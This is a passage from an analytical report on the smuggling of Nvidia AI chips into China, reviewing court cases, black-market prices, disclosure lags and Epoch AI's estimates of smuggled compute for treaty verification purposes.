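| 34 | Long Wins, another company | Some through Indonesia, the rest through Japan |
| 56 | Flying Tiger | Seized in Taiwan before export to Japan |

The 74 servers that allegedly reached China would hold 592 B300s, at eight chips each. A B300 has about the same 16-bit speed as a B200, so this comes to about 1,350 H100e.

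A count based only on the sale would put all 1,040 chips in Taiwan. If the indictment is correct, an auditor should move 592 of them to China's count and leave the 448 seized chips in Taiwan's while they remain there. Export papers may already have moved some of the 592 into the counts for Indonesia or Japan, but Bloomberg does not say how many servers took each route. It also doesn't say how the papers described the direct shipment to China. If they described it accurately, Taiwan's customs records already list those servers as exports to China.

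In the Taiwan case, the number of servers, the chip model and the two Chinese purchases are public, even though the Nvidia manager was reportedly charged with forgery and breach of trust. The type of offence therefore does not by itself explain why so little is known about Aperia's servers. Taiwan had the advantage of catching the last batch before it left. The servers in the Singapore case had gone to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said his government had "no visibility beyond our borders".

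### Whether other countries could see the files

Singapore's files should be most useful for tracing the first part of each server's route. The police have access to the buyers' statements, the seized records and the details of Aperia's 41 sales. This evidence could be used to correct the end user named in the suppliers' records and to identify the next company for an auditor to ask. Singapore needs records from abroad to trace the servers further, and it has had trouble getting them.

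A Singaporean ministry said in November 2026 that investigators could not rely on companies' declarations alone and had to check them against records in the countries that servers came from and went to, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. But Singapore received little help when it asked the US Justice Department and the FBI about Super Micro. By April 2026, three weeks after prosecutors unsealed the indictment in the Manhattan case, the United States had also shared no information with Singapore about any Singaporean involvement in it.

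Malaysia and Singapore have described their cooperation differently. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that he had asked Malaysia for information about the servers. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements may be true, since Anwar was answering questions about Megaspeed and Shanmugam's request may have been informal. Nobody has publicly matched Singapore's records of servers leaving for Malaysia with Malaysia's records of what arrived and left again.

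That comparison would be more useful than either country's files alone. If both sets listed serial numbers, an auditor could see which of the 917 servers entered Malaysia, which left under an accurate description and which should still be there. Any of these last servers that could not be found might have gone to China, or to a third country.

Singapore is working with the United States on a way to share information for enforcing US export controls, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Treaty inspectors would need wider access. A channel between the two governments would not automatically open Singapore's police files to an international body, let alone to Chinese inspectors checking Malaysia's declaration. Governments might release more after the trials, but they would probably still protect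 informants and companies' commercial information.

China does not recognise Taiwan's government and might reject its police evidence, but inspectors could use Taiwan's case files without accepting the prosecutors' account. Super Micro's factory records should list the serial numbers of all 130 servers, and investigators can check those records against the 56 they seized. If China admitted inspectors to its data centres, they could look for the other 74 by reading the identifiers stored in the machines. A match would show where a server was, regardless of who supplied the list.

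## The resale of diverted chips inside China

Court files in the smuggling cases contain little about what happened to the chips after they reached China. Most of the evidence comes from reporters who interviewed sellers, and from researchers who searched Chinese purchasing notices and Asian trade data.

The market is fairly open because China does not consider these sales illegal, according to Swanson and Fu's August 2024 New York Times investigation, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* adds that anyone who has paid the proper taxes may trade the chips. A broker in Shenzhen can sign a contract that gives the true model and quantity, while a smuggler in California has to lie to the manufacturer. Accurate sales papers may therefore exist in China for chips whose export papers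 are false, but foreign inspectors would need the Chinese government's help to see those sales papers.

Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, according to an April 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard. An invoice might therefore name a data centre operator when a technology company is using the chips.

### Brokers and their orders

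In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising Nvidia chips and that buyers could usually get them within weeks. Some offered servers with eight high-end chips for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024). Epoch AI notes that the Journal's reporters were in direct contact with 25 of the distributors, and that many sellers got dozens of chips a month. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* describes one small-scale smuggler, a student who flew from Singapore with six Nvidia cards in his luggage and declared them at $100 each.

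The New York Times reported larger orders a month later. According to Epoch AI, its reporters identified nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner said he had shipped servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message arranging delivery that April for $103 million.

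The Information, a technology news site, reported an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

Much of this evidence comes from sellers' own claims, and brokers have an interest in appearing well stocked. The same problem affects the 132 listings for restricted chips that CNAS researchers found when they searched three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, but the researchers warn that the data is patchy and probably unreliable. If three brokers each advertise the same 1,200 chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, the listings add up to 3,600. Such listings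 are good evidence of an active market, but estimating a national total from them requires further assumptions about how much each vendor sells.

An order in the Hao Global case is better documented. The Wire China reports that in October 2024 the company bought 60 H100 baseboards from the server builder Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order may have contained 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The boards travelled from North Carolina to New York, then to Singapore and Hong Kong.

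Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, lists 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case as believed to have reached China. That is a better figure for how many chips arrived than the 4,500 implied by the $160 million in Hsu's plea, because the $160 million includes attempted exports.

A buyer of baseboards has to install them in a server. If a Chinese company installs them in its own server, the case will have no foreign builder's serial number to lead an inspector to them. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study of Chinese military and government purchasing by the data company WireScreen, found that procurement records often concealed the presence of American chips in "domestic" servers.

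### A billion dollars in three months

Demand rose after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times estimated that sellers in China sold at least $1 billion worth of banned chips over the next three months. The newspaper based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Contracts are stronger evidence than advertisements because they record the price and quantity both parties agreed on.

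The most popular product was the B200. A rack of eight cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $490,000), roughly 50 per cent above the US price. One seller, which Business Today (2025) describes as a Shanghai distributor called Gate of the Era, handled nearly $400 million of these systems. At the quoted prices, that is between 6,500 and 7,600 chips.

If the whole $1 billion was spent on B200 racks at the middle of that price range, it bought about 17,600 chips, or 40,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that only 55 per cent were B200s and estimates about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

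But an auditor should not add the Financial Times figure to the Super Micro estimate, because the two may count some of the same servers. With a 50 per cent markup, the $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted during the same period would have sold for $765 million in China, about three-quarters of the newspaper's figure. Epoch AI says the extent of the overlap is unclear. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products, but also Dell's and Asus's.

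Brokers can also sell to one another. If an importer sells a server to a broker for $400,000 and the broker sells it to a data centre for $470,000, the two sales come to $870,000, but only one server has entered the country. Unless the newspaper removed such repeat sales, the $1 billion in sales could include some chips more than once.

Nvidia has said that building data centres from smuggled products is inefficient and that it does not service those products. But Business Today, citing Reuters, reports that unauthorised repair shops in Shenzhen work on banned chips. Repairs could keep some chips running long after an auditor has assumed they were scrapped.

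### What prices reveal about supply

The price of the newer B300 server almost doubled in early 2026. The last row of the table comes from a later Financial Times report, which Tom's Hardware relayed in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | about a third lower |
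| Late 2025 | B300 | about 4 million yuan | about $500,000 |
| April 2026 | B300 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 |
| Later in 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | nearly $400,000 |

The two reports disagree about the US price, so the markup in 2026 could have been anywhere from about 80 to 175 per cent.

Reuters' sources attributed the shortage to the crackdown on smuggling, particularly the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March. That is plausible, but the price does not show how far supply fell, because demand was growing too. Three Chinese AI developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, each reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Buyers couldn't turn to lawful H200s either. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs had orders to block them, and that months after Washington approved the exports,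 Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company.

Older chips became more valuable too. The price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Owners therefore had good reason to keep A100s running or sell them, and an auditor who assumed that chips retire after five years would probably undercount the chips still in use.

The markup also affects estimates of how many chips a sum of money bought. At the Earthmade price of about $35,250 a chip, the $103 million order reported by the New York Times would be about 2,900 chips, but the seller said it contained just over 2,000. An auditor should use Chinese prices for sales inside China and export prices for the sums in US indictments.

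### Purchasing notices and trade data

Chinese universities and government bodies publish records of many of their purchases. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders and found that ten Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips in servers from Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte between November 2023 and February 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reports. For the New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

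A newer search, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (September 2026), covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and finds at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The restricted chips were often a small part of a large, mixed order, which makes them easy to miss.

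These notices show who bought a chip, but not when it entered China. A university that bought an A100 in 2025 might have received one that Nvidia had lawfully sold to China before the controls. Adding that chip to China's total would count it twice, since the export records already include it. An H100 is better evidence of diversion because it was barely on the market before the first controls.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than Earthmade paid for one H100 server. An earlier study by the research group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. Some of these six may be among the 50.

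At the Earthmade price, $13.4 million would buy about 380 chips. Adding the 56 from the contracts brings the total to fewer than 440, which is smaller than Hao Global's single order from Lenovo if all the baseboards were full.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. This argument is strong, since the search would miss shipments labelled as computer parts, like those in Operation Gatekeeper, and private companies' purchases made without a public tender. C4ADS also argues, reasonably, that the appearance of any cases in public records indicates a wider problem, but this doesn't show how much wider it is.

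### Scattered in small lots or gathered in data centres

Most of the publicly named buyers bought very few chips. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Beihang University in Beijing had bought a workstation with four A100s and that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a system with eight. The Wall Street Journal's 2024 reporting also suggested quantities that would suit a start-up or small research institution but not a technology giant.

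But a search of public tenders will mostly find public institutions, and large private buyers don't need to advertise. The single order for 2,400 H100s also covered as many chips as 600 purchases the size of Beihang's, so most buyers could be small even if most of the chips are in large data centres.

Some evidence points to large clusters, though it is less well documented. In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that these were probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

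The Information reported earlier that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips, according to The Decoder. Dealers allegedly took servers apart, got the hardware through customs under false pretences and reassembled it in China. They preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move and maintain. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said Alibaba was a final customer for the Super Micro servers, which Alibaba denies.

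Chips bought in small orders may also end up in the same building. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the Financial Times investigation found a network of third-party data centre operators and middlemen. For example, an operator could buy 200 chips from each of ten brokers, install all 2,000 at one site and rent them to companies that don't want the hardware on their books. An inspector would then find one large cluster that sales records show only as many small purchases. Costello reports that military buyers also increasingly turned to firms that rent out computing capacity.

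Most diverted chips are probably in lots of hundreds or thousands. The known large orders contain far more chips than all the purchases found in the tender searches, and the biggest alleged schemes sold whole servers by the hundred. This is an inference from orders, and nobody has published an inventory of the sites.

The size of a lot greatly affects what its owner can do with it. By the calculations used for the draft treaty, 2,400 H100s could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about five days, while Beihang's four A100s (about 1.3 H100e) would need some 25 years. Those four chips could still run existing models or support weapons research, but they could not realistically exceed a limit on training.

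Small lots are much harder to find. An inspector could check 2,400 chips at one data centre in a single visit, but might have to visit 600 universities and offices if each had four. The draft treaty avoids most of that work by covering only clusters above 16 H100e. Even the 2,400-chip cluster would be well below the 10,000 H100e at which satellites and aircraft become useful, and the smugglers have falsified the export records that inspectors would otherwise use to locate it.

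A buyer can also combine small lots into a large one. Two eight-chip H100 servers have exactly 16 H100e, so the draft would let a company keep them outside a monitored facility. If 150 companies each had two of these servers, one buyer could buy all 2,400 chips through sales that are legal under current Chinese law. A treaty that exempted small clusters would therefore need rules on reselling their chips.

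## What the cases share and where they differ

The smuggling cases involved up to five kinds of false record. Sale papers named a false end user, and export papers gave a false destination. Labels and customs descriptions misidentified the product. Inspection reports recorded replicas as real servers, or approved a site that could not run the servers. An installed inventory, which lists the machines at a data centre, can also become false without anyone lying, if somebody moves servers out after the owner lists them.

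The table compares nine cases on these points. Its contents are allegations unless the last column lists a guilty plea, and the Megaspeed figures come from press reports. EconoTimes reports that the US cases have produced judgments but does not say which defendants they concern, so some entries in the last column may be out of date.

| Case | Where the record became false | True records that survive, and who holds them | Quantity | Legal status |
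|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade | End user, destination | Sales file (manufacturer); email and bank records (prosecutors) | 27 servers in one order; over $300 million in all | Indictment |
| Hao Global | End user, destination, product identity | Sales file (Lenovo); payment records (prosecutors) | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Guilty pleas |
| Gong and Yuan | End user, destination, product identity | Seized chips and an agent's observations (US government) | Over $30 million of equipment seized; no figure for exports | Charged; both plead not guilty |
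| Janford Realtor | End user, destination | Payment records (prosecutors) | 400 A100s | Indictment |
| ALX Solutions | End user, destination, product identity | Sales file (Super Micro); phone messages and bank records (prosecutors) | At least 21 shipments | Criminal complaint |
| Super Micro | End user, destination, inspection | Factory records (Super Micro); messages and camera footage (prosecutors) | Servers worth at least $510 million | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
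| Megaspeed | Possibly installed inventory | Sales files (Nvidia and server builders); import records (customs) | About 50,000 chips unlocated | Investigation, no charges |
| Aperia and Li Ming | End user, possibly destination | Sales files (Dell, Super Micro, Asus); seized records (Singapore police) | 917 servers that Aperia resold | Charges; Aperia contests them |
| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | End user, destination, inspection | Factory records (Super Micro); 56 seized servers (prosecutors) | 74 servers with B300s | Indictment |

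The figure of 1,776 chips for Hao Global fits the other evidence. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of its chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That is about $28,000 a chip, between the roughly $35,250 that Earthmade paid and the $22,500 that the Lenovo order implies if every board was full.

### What recurs

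In most of the cases, an established company first sold genuine chips to a buyer it was allowed to supply, and the sale looked lawful. The customers in China were paying for working chips, so the model and quantity in the seller's records are probably right even where the end user listed there is false.

The seller's records can also contradict the buyer's export papers. ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. ALX's export papers named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. An auditor with both sets of papers could have checked whether the chips declared for Japan were exported there, and asked about any that had gone to Malaysia instead.

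Many of the buyers had little visible use for AI servers. Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global was inactive for ten years until October 2024, when it began ordering chips from a vacant office suite. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Janford was a property company that had made no property deals. According to the Super Micro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying.

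Flying Tiger had the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that the company presented a quotation for data-centre space in place of a lease. The site that inspectors visited lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 B300 servers, but nobody objected. Checking each buyer's orders against its electricity supply would probably have raised doubts about several of these companies. That check would have worked less well for Megaspeed, which ran real data centres and had paying customers.

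The goods usually passed through a country to which exporters could ship without a licence, most often Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. EconoTimes reports that the licence requirements of November 2026 cover those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil, except where the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The requirements do not cover Japan, which the Taiwan defendants allegedly used. According to Tom's Hardware, 8 of the 74 servers went to a Japanese company the defendants controlled and then through Hong Kong to China. Another 50 went through Indonesia, and 16 went directly to China. At eight chips a server, an auditor may have to remove up to 400 chips from Indonesia's count and 64 from Japan's.

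### What differs

Some smugglers allegedly had help inside the companies that were supposed to check them. Three men charged in Georgia had no such help and never received a server. In January 2024 one of them asked the seller to copy his two partners into an email about its compliance review, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*. The seller replied that one partner's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was copied in. In February the chip maker tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The order fell through, although the buyer had already paid more than $20 million.

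In Taiwan, by contrast, a Super Micro manager allegedly coached Flying Tiger through the review. Tom's Hardware reports that a second manager learned where the servers were really going and took a share of the commissions.

Smugglers can operate without insiders, as Hao Global did when it deceived Lenovo, but insiders make the seller's compliance file less useful to an auditor. The seller's notes in the Georgia case are independent evidence about the buyer, while the files on Company-1 and Flying Tiger include some of what the alleged smugglers wanted in them.

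The size of the buyer also affects how many entries one investigation can correct. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from one builder, so a single set of factory records could correct thousands of entries. The student who flew to China with six cards in his luggage accounts for six chips. Investigators would have to solve 80 cases like his to correct as many entries as they could from Hao Global's order from Lenovo, if the boards in that order were full.

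Most of the defendants allegedly falsified papers without altering the hardware, so an inspector in China could still match a server to its sale. The relabelling in New Jersey may have made that impossible for some chips. The replicas in the Super Micro case instead made the inspection itself unreliable.

### How long the shipments stayed hidden

The disclosure lag is the time between a diverted shipment and the first public account of it. In six of the cases, the date of a shipment is clear enough to calculate this lag.

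| Case | Shipment | First public account | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade | January 2024 | October 2026 | About 33 months |
| Hao Global | 25 November 2024 | 8 December 2025 | Just over 12 months |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 to 13 months |
| Super Micro | Late April to mid-May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| ALX Solutions | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 months |
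| Flying Tiger | January 2026 (the 16 direct to China) | August 2026 | 7 months at most |

The median is about 11 months. The Taiwan figure is a maximum, because news of the investigation may have come out before the indictment.

Investigators often knew much earlier than the public. Federal agents stopped 32 of Hao Global's chips in Atlanta in February 2025 and arrested its owner in May, but the court did not unseal the records until December, so more than half of the 12 months passed after the arrest. In the Super Micro case, BIS asked for a hold on shipments to Company-1 about three months after the alleged burst of diversion and seven months before the indictment became public. Treaty inspectors with access to confidential files could have corrected both counts sooner.

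A prompt report from the seller does not guarantee early disclosure. Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement about the attempted purchases in Georgia, according to The Daily Signal, but the charges became public in March 2026, 29 months after the first order. No chips moved, so the 29 months do not count as a disclosure lag, but a successful shipment could stay secret just as long.

The first public account of a case may also give no quantity. Singapore's case became public in February 2025, but the police did not publish the figure of 917 servers until November 2026, 21 to 30 months after Aperia sold them. An auditor could not have corrected the count without that figure.

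### Why the typical lag is longer

These lags are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only shipments that have been disclosed. For example, a shipment from January 2026 could appear in the table by early December 2026 only if it was disclosed within 11 months.

Suppose smugglers make 300 shipments at the start of each of three years. A third of each year's shipments become public after 12 months, a third after 24 and a third after 36, so the true average lag is 24 months. At the end of the third year, the public would know about 300 shipments with a lag of 12 months, 200 with a lag of 24 and 100 with a lag of 36. The average for these 600 is only 20 months. The other 300 would still be hidden, and any shipment that never became public would never be included in the average.

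The choice of shipment within each case makes the lag look even shorter. Prosecutors describe in detail the shipments they can best prove, and these may come late in a scheme. The ALX figure uses a shipment from December 2024, but the Justice Department says the company's illegal exports began in October 2022, 34 months before the case became public. The Indian Express reports that the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, about a year and a half before the shipments in the table. Earthmade allegedly bought servers in 2023 as well, so its earliest shipments may have stayed hidden for more than three and a half years.

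### Which errors an investigation can reverse

An auditor can correct an error in the paperwork if the original sale file survives along with some evidence of where the goods went. False end users and false destinations are the easiest to correct, especially when the same people shipped repeatedly. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier transactions. This can happen even after a long lag, and the email about Earthmade's 27 servers was still useful after 33 months.

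A false inspection report is also fairly easy to correct once someone exposes it, because the auditor can consult the builder's factory records.

A false product description is harder to undo. Hao Global's papers described its goods as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to KEDT. The guilty plea helped connect those goods to the chips from Lenovo.

When only the installed inventory is wrong, an auditor may learn how many chips are missing but not where they went, as is the case with Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.

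Some diversion leaves no obvious sign that anything was wrong. If the student with the six cards had not spoken to a reporter, nobody would have had a reason to question the sale. A shell buyer that sends one shipment and then closes can also escape notice, because its false entries look like millions of true ones.

So far the public evidence gives the number, model and alleged or admitted arrival in China for only four batches: Earthmade's 27 servers, Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, Janford's 400 A100s and the 592 B300s from Taiwan. Together they come to about 3,500 H100e, if Earthmade's servers held eight chips each. That is roughly a quarter of the 14,500 H100e that $510 million might have bought from Super Micro. The builders' serial numbers could add much more, but they are not public.

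### The known cases are not a random sample

The table shows which methods smugglers have used, but not how common each one is. Sellers reported the Georgia orders, an anonymous tip started Singapore's investigation, and the last 56 servers in Taiwan attracted attention when their export papers named Japan. Smugglers are more likely to be detected in these ways when they buy from large companies, place large orders or send goods past an alert customs office.

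Suppose 50 smuggling groups take payment directly from China and another 50 route it through a respectable intermediary. If investigators catch 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, they will have 20 cases with direct payments and 5 without. Direct payment would appear in 80 per cent of known cases, although only half of the smugglers used it. Flying Tiger allegedly took the more careful approach, ordering through Albatron, a listed distributor. Super Micro never examined where the money came from.

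The dates of the cases are also a poor guide to when smuggling grew. The May 2025 arrest in the Hao Global case, which Ganjei described as the first in an AI diversion case, came two and a half years after the controls began. The cluster of prosecutions since then partly reflects a change in enforcement.

Every diversion case known to Epoch AI involved middlemen. Most smuggled chips may travel this way, but middlemen are also easier for reporters to find because they have to advertise. A Chinese company that imported chips itself through a foreign subsidiary would not need to advertise, so it would be harder to find.

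This selection makes diversion look easier to correct for than it is. Prosecutors build their cases from emails, phones and payments, and an auditor needs much the same evidence to correct a count of each country's chips. If a smuggling group left no such evidence, its shipments are probably missing from the table and its chips are still counted in the wrong country's total.

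## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled to China

Only some of the smuggling has been discovered, so estimates of the total require guessing how much has not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, published the most detailed estimate on 29 April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China and excludes those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

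Epoch AI built two models. The diversion model starts with chips that allegedly left the lawful supply chain, and the resale model starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. Epoch AI treats every smuggled chip as passing through both stages, so the models should give similar totals. The median is about 530,000 H100e in the diversion model and about 700,000 in the resale model. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and calculate the total to show how widely the totals vary.

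### From the alleged cases to a total

The diversion model starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89 per cent of the total. Epoch AI believes that Megaspeed and Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, are different companies, so it does not expect the two cases to overlap.

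Epoch AI then makes three adjustments. First, it allows for chips that may never have reached China, by an amount that depends on the evidence in each case. For Super Micro, which involves an indictment, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. For Megaspeed, which rests only on press reporting, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips were. Second, it applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Third, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light, for which its median is 25 per cent.

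The table follows these steps using the middle value of each range, in H100e.

| Step | Super Micro | Megaspeed | Other ten cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged | 141,000 | 111,000 | 30,000 | 282,000 |
| Middle of the range for each case | 106,000 | 55,500 | 30,000 | 191,000 |
| Times 80 per cent accuracy | 85,000 | 44,000 | 24,000 | 153,000 |
| Divided by 25 per cent detection | 338,000 | 178,000 | 96,000 | 612,000 |

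The result is somewhat above Epoch AI's median of 530,000, probably mostly because of the detection rate. The last step has by far the largest effect, adding about 459,000 H100e that nobody has reported, three times the total in the discounted cases.

Epoch AI's starting figure for Super Micro may be too high. It converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or $31,250 a chip. Earthmade paid about $35,250 a chip for H100s, an older model. The Financial Times' prices for July 2025 imply that an eight-chip B200 server cost about $300,000 in the United States. The earlier estimate of up to 91,000 H100e for the same money used an illustrative price of $500,000. At $300,000 for a B200 server and Earthmade's price for an H100 server, the money would buy about 68,000 chips, half of each type, or 112,000 H100e. The total would be about 120,000 H100e if a B200 counted as 2.5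 H100e, roughly as in Epoch AI's figures, instead of 2.3.

Some of the smaller entries are also based on dollar amounts. Epoch AI's values for Li Ming and Aperia, $140 million and $250 million, add up to the $390 million that CNAS gives for the servers in the Singapore case. The police never said that all of that money was spent on H100s.

### Which detection rate Epoch AI used

Epoch AI's main text gives a median detection rate of 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent. One of its notes gives a median of 24.5 per cent and a range of 10 to 60 per cent. The published account doesn't explain the difference, but the results offer some evidence about which range Epoch AI used.

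The median in the note fits the narrower range exactly if the rate follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is then the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is √(0.10 × 0.60), or 24.5 per cent, for a range of 10 to 60 per cent and 28.3 per cent for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

The published totals support the opposite conclusion. The table below compares them with a rough reconstruction of the diversion model under each range. The reconstruction treats every value in the Super Micro and Megaspeed ranges as equally likely and counts the other cases in full before applying the accuracy discount.

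| | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with 10–60 per cent | about 620,000 | 230,000 to 1.7 million |
| Reconstruction with 10–80 per cent | about 540,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Published by Epoch AI | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI therefore probably used 10 to 80 per cent for the published figures, and the note may describe another version of the model. Its conclusion also mentions 10 and 80 per cent. The match isn't proof, since Epoch AI may have applied further discounts to the smaller cases. Someone with the code could check. The choice of range moves the median by about 80,000 H100e, much less than the uncertainty in the rate.

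### Why the detection rate is so uncertain

Epoch AI inferred the detection rate from research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent is. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than drug smuggling, because the offenders leave financial records and catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The argument is sensible, but tax authorities have audited taxpayers for decades, while the first arrests in the known AI chip cases came only in February 2025, in Singapore.

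A detection rate borrowed from other crimes might also measure the share of groups caught, while the diversion model requires the share of chips caught. If ten groups each smuggle 1,000 chips and an eleventh smuggles 90,000, investigators who catch only the eleventh have found 9 per cent of the groups but 90 per cent of the chips.

Two companies, Company-1 and Megaspeed, dominate the list. A detection rate of 25 per cent would mean that for every H100e they actually sent to China, another three went there unnoticed. Thousands of small shipments could make up that amount, but it is less plausible that several more schemes of this size stayed hidden, given that Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and Company-1 was one of Super Micro's 15 biggest buyers.

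It would be reasonable to use separate detection rates for large and small schemes. If investigators and reporters have found 80 per cent of the capacity that moved through schemes the size of these two, but only 10 per cent of the rest, the discounted cases in the first table imply a total of about 400,000 H100e. If they have found 25 per cent of the rest, the total falls to about 260,000. Nobody has good evidence for either pair of rates, but both are plausible, and both give a total well below Epoch AI's median.

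### Vendors multiplied by sales

Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that bypass the vendors, so it doesn't require a detection rate for smuggling schemes. Epoch AI took the basic method and several inputs from CNAS, which had used the newspaper reports on Chinese dealers.

Epoch AI estimates that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in 2024, and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 that year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, and multiplying them gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such vendors, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent. Dividing by 0.82 to include the other smuggled chips raises the total to 144,000.

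That is still too low as an average, because a few very large vendors could sell far more than the rest. If vendors' sales follow a lognormal distribution, the average vendor sells about 2,700 chips a year and the total is nearly 250,000. Epoch AI's final estimate for 2024, which also draws on the diversion model, is 169,000 chips.

Epoch AI's simulation also assumes that vendors' sales partly rise and fall together, combining a shared market effect with individual variation. If sales varied independently, high and low values would largely cancel out across the 75 vendors, making the total look far more certain than it is. Assuming that every vendor sold the same uncertain amount would make the range unrealistically wide, because nothing would cancel out.

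For 2025 it widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. For the months when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China, it also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor to 40,000 chips a year, to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era, which had reported sales of nearly $400 million.

The top of the range for each vendor's sales is almost 60 times the bottom. Reporters had spoken to only a few dozen dealers, some of whom may have exaggerated or sold the same chips to one another. The resale model therefore gives a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e. Since the discounted allegations total 153,000 H100e, this range implies a detection rate anywhere from about 7 to 67 per cent, which does little to narrow the main uncertainty in the diversion model.

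### Why the combined estimate looks more certain

Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments give more specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000. Epoch AI attributes this to the long tail of high values in both distributions.

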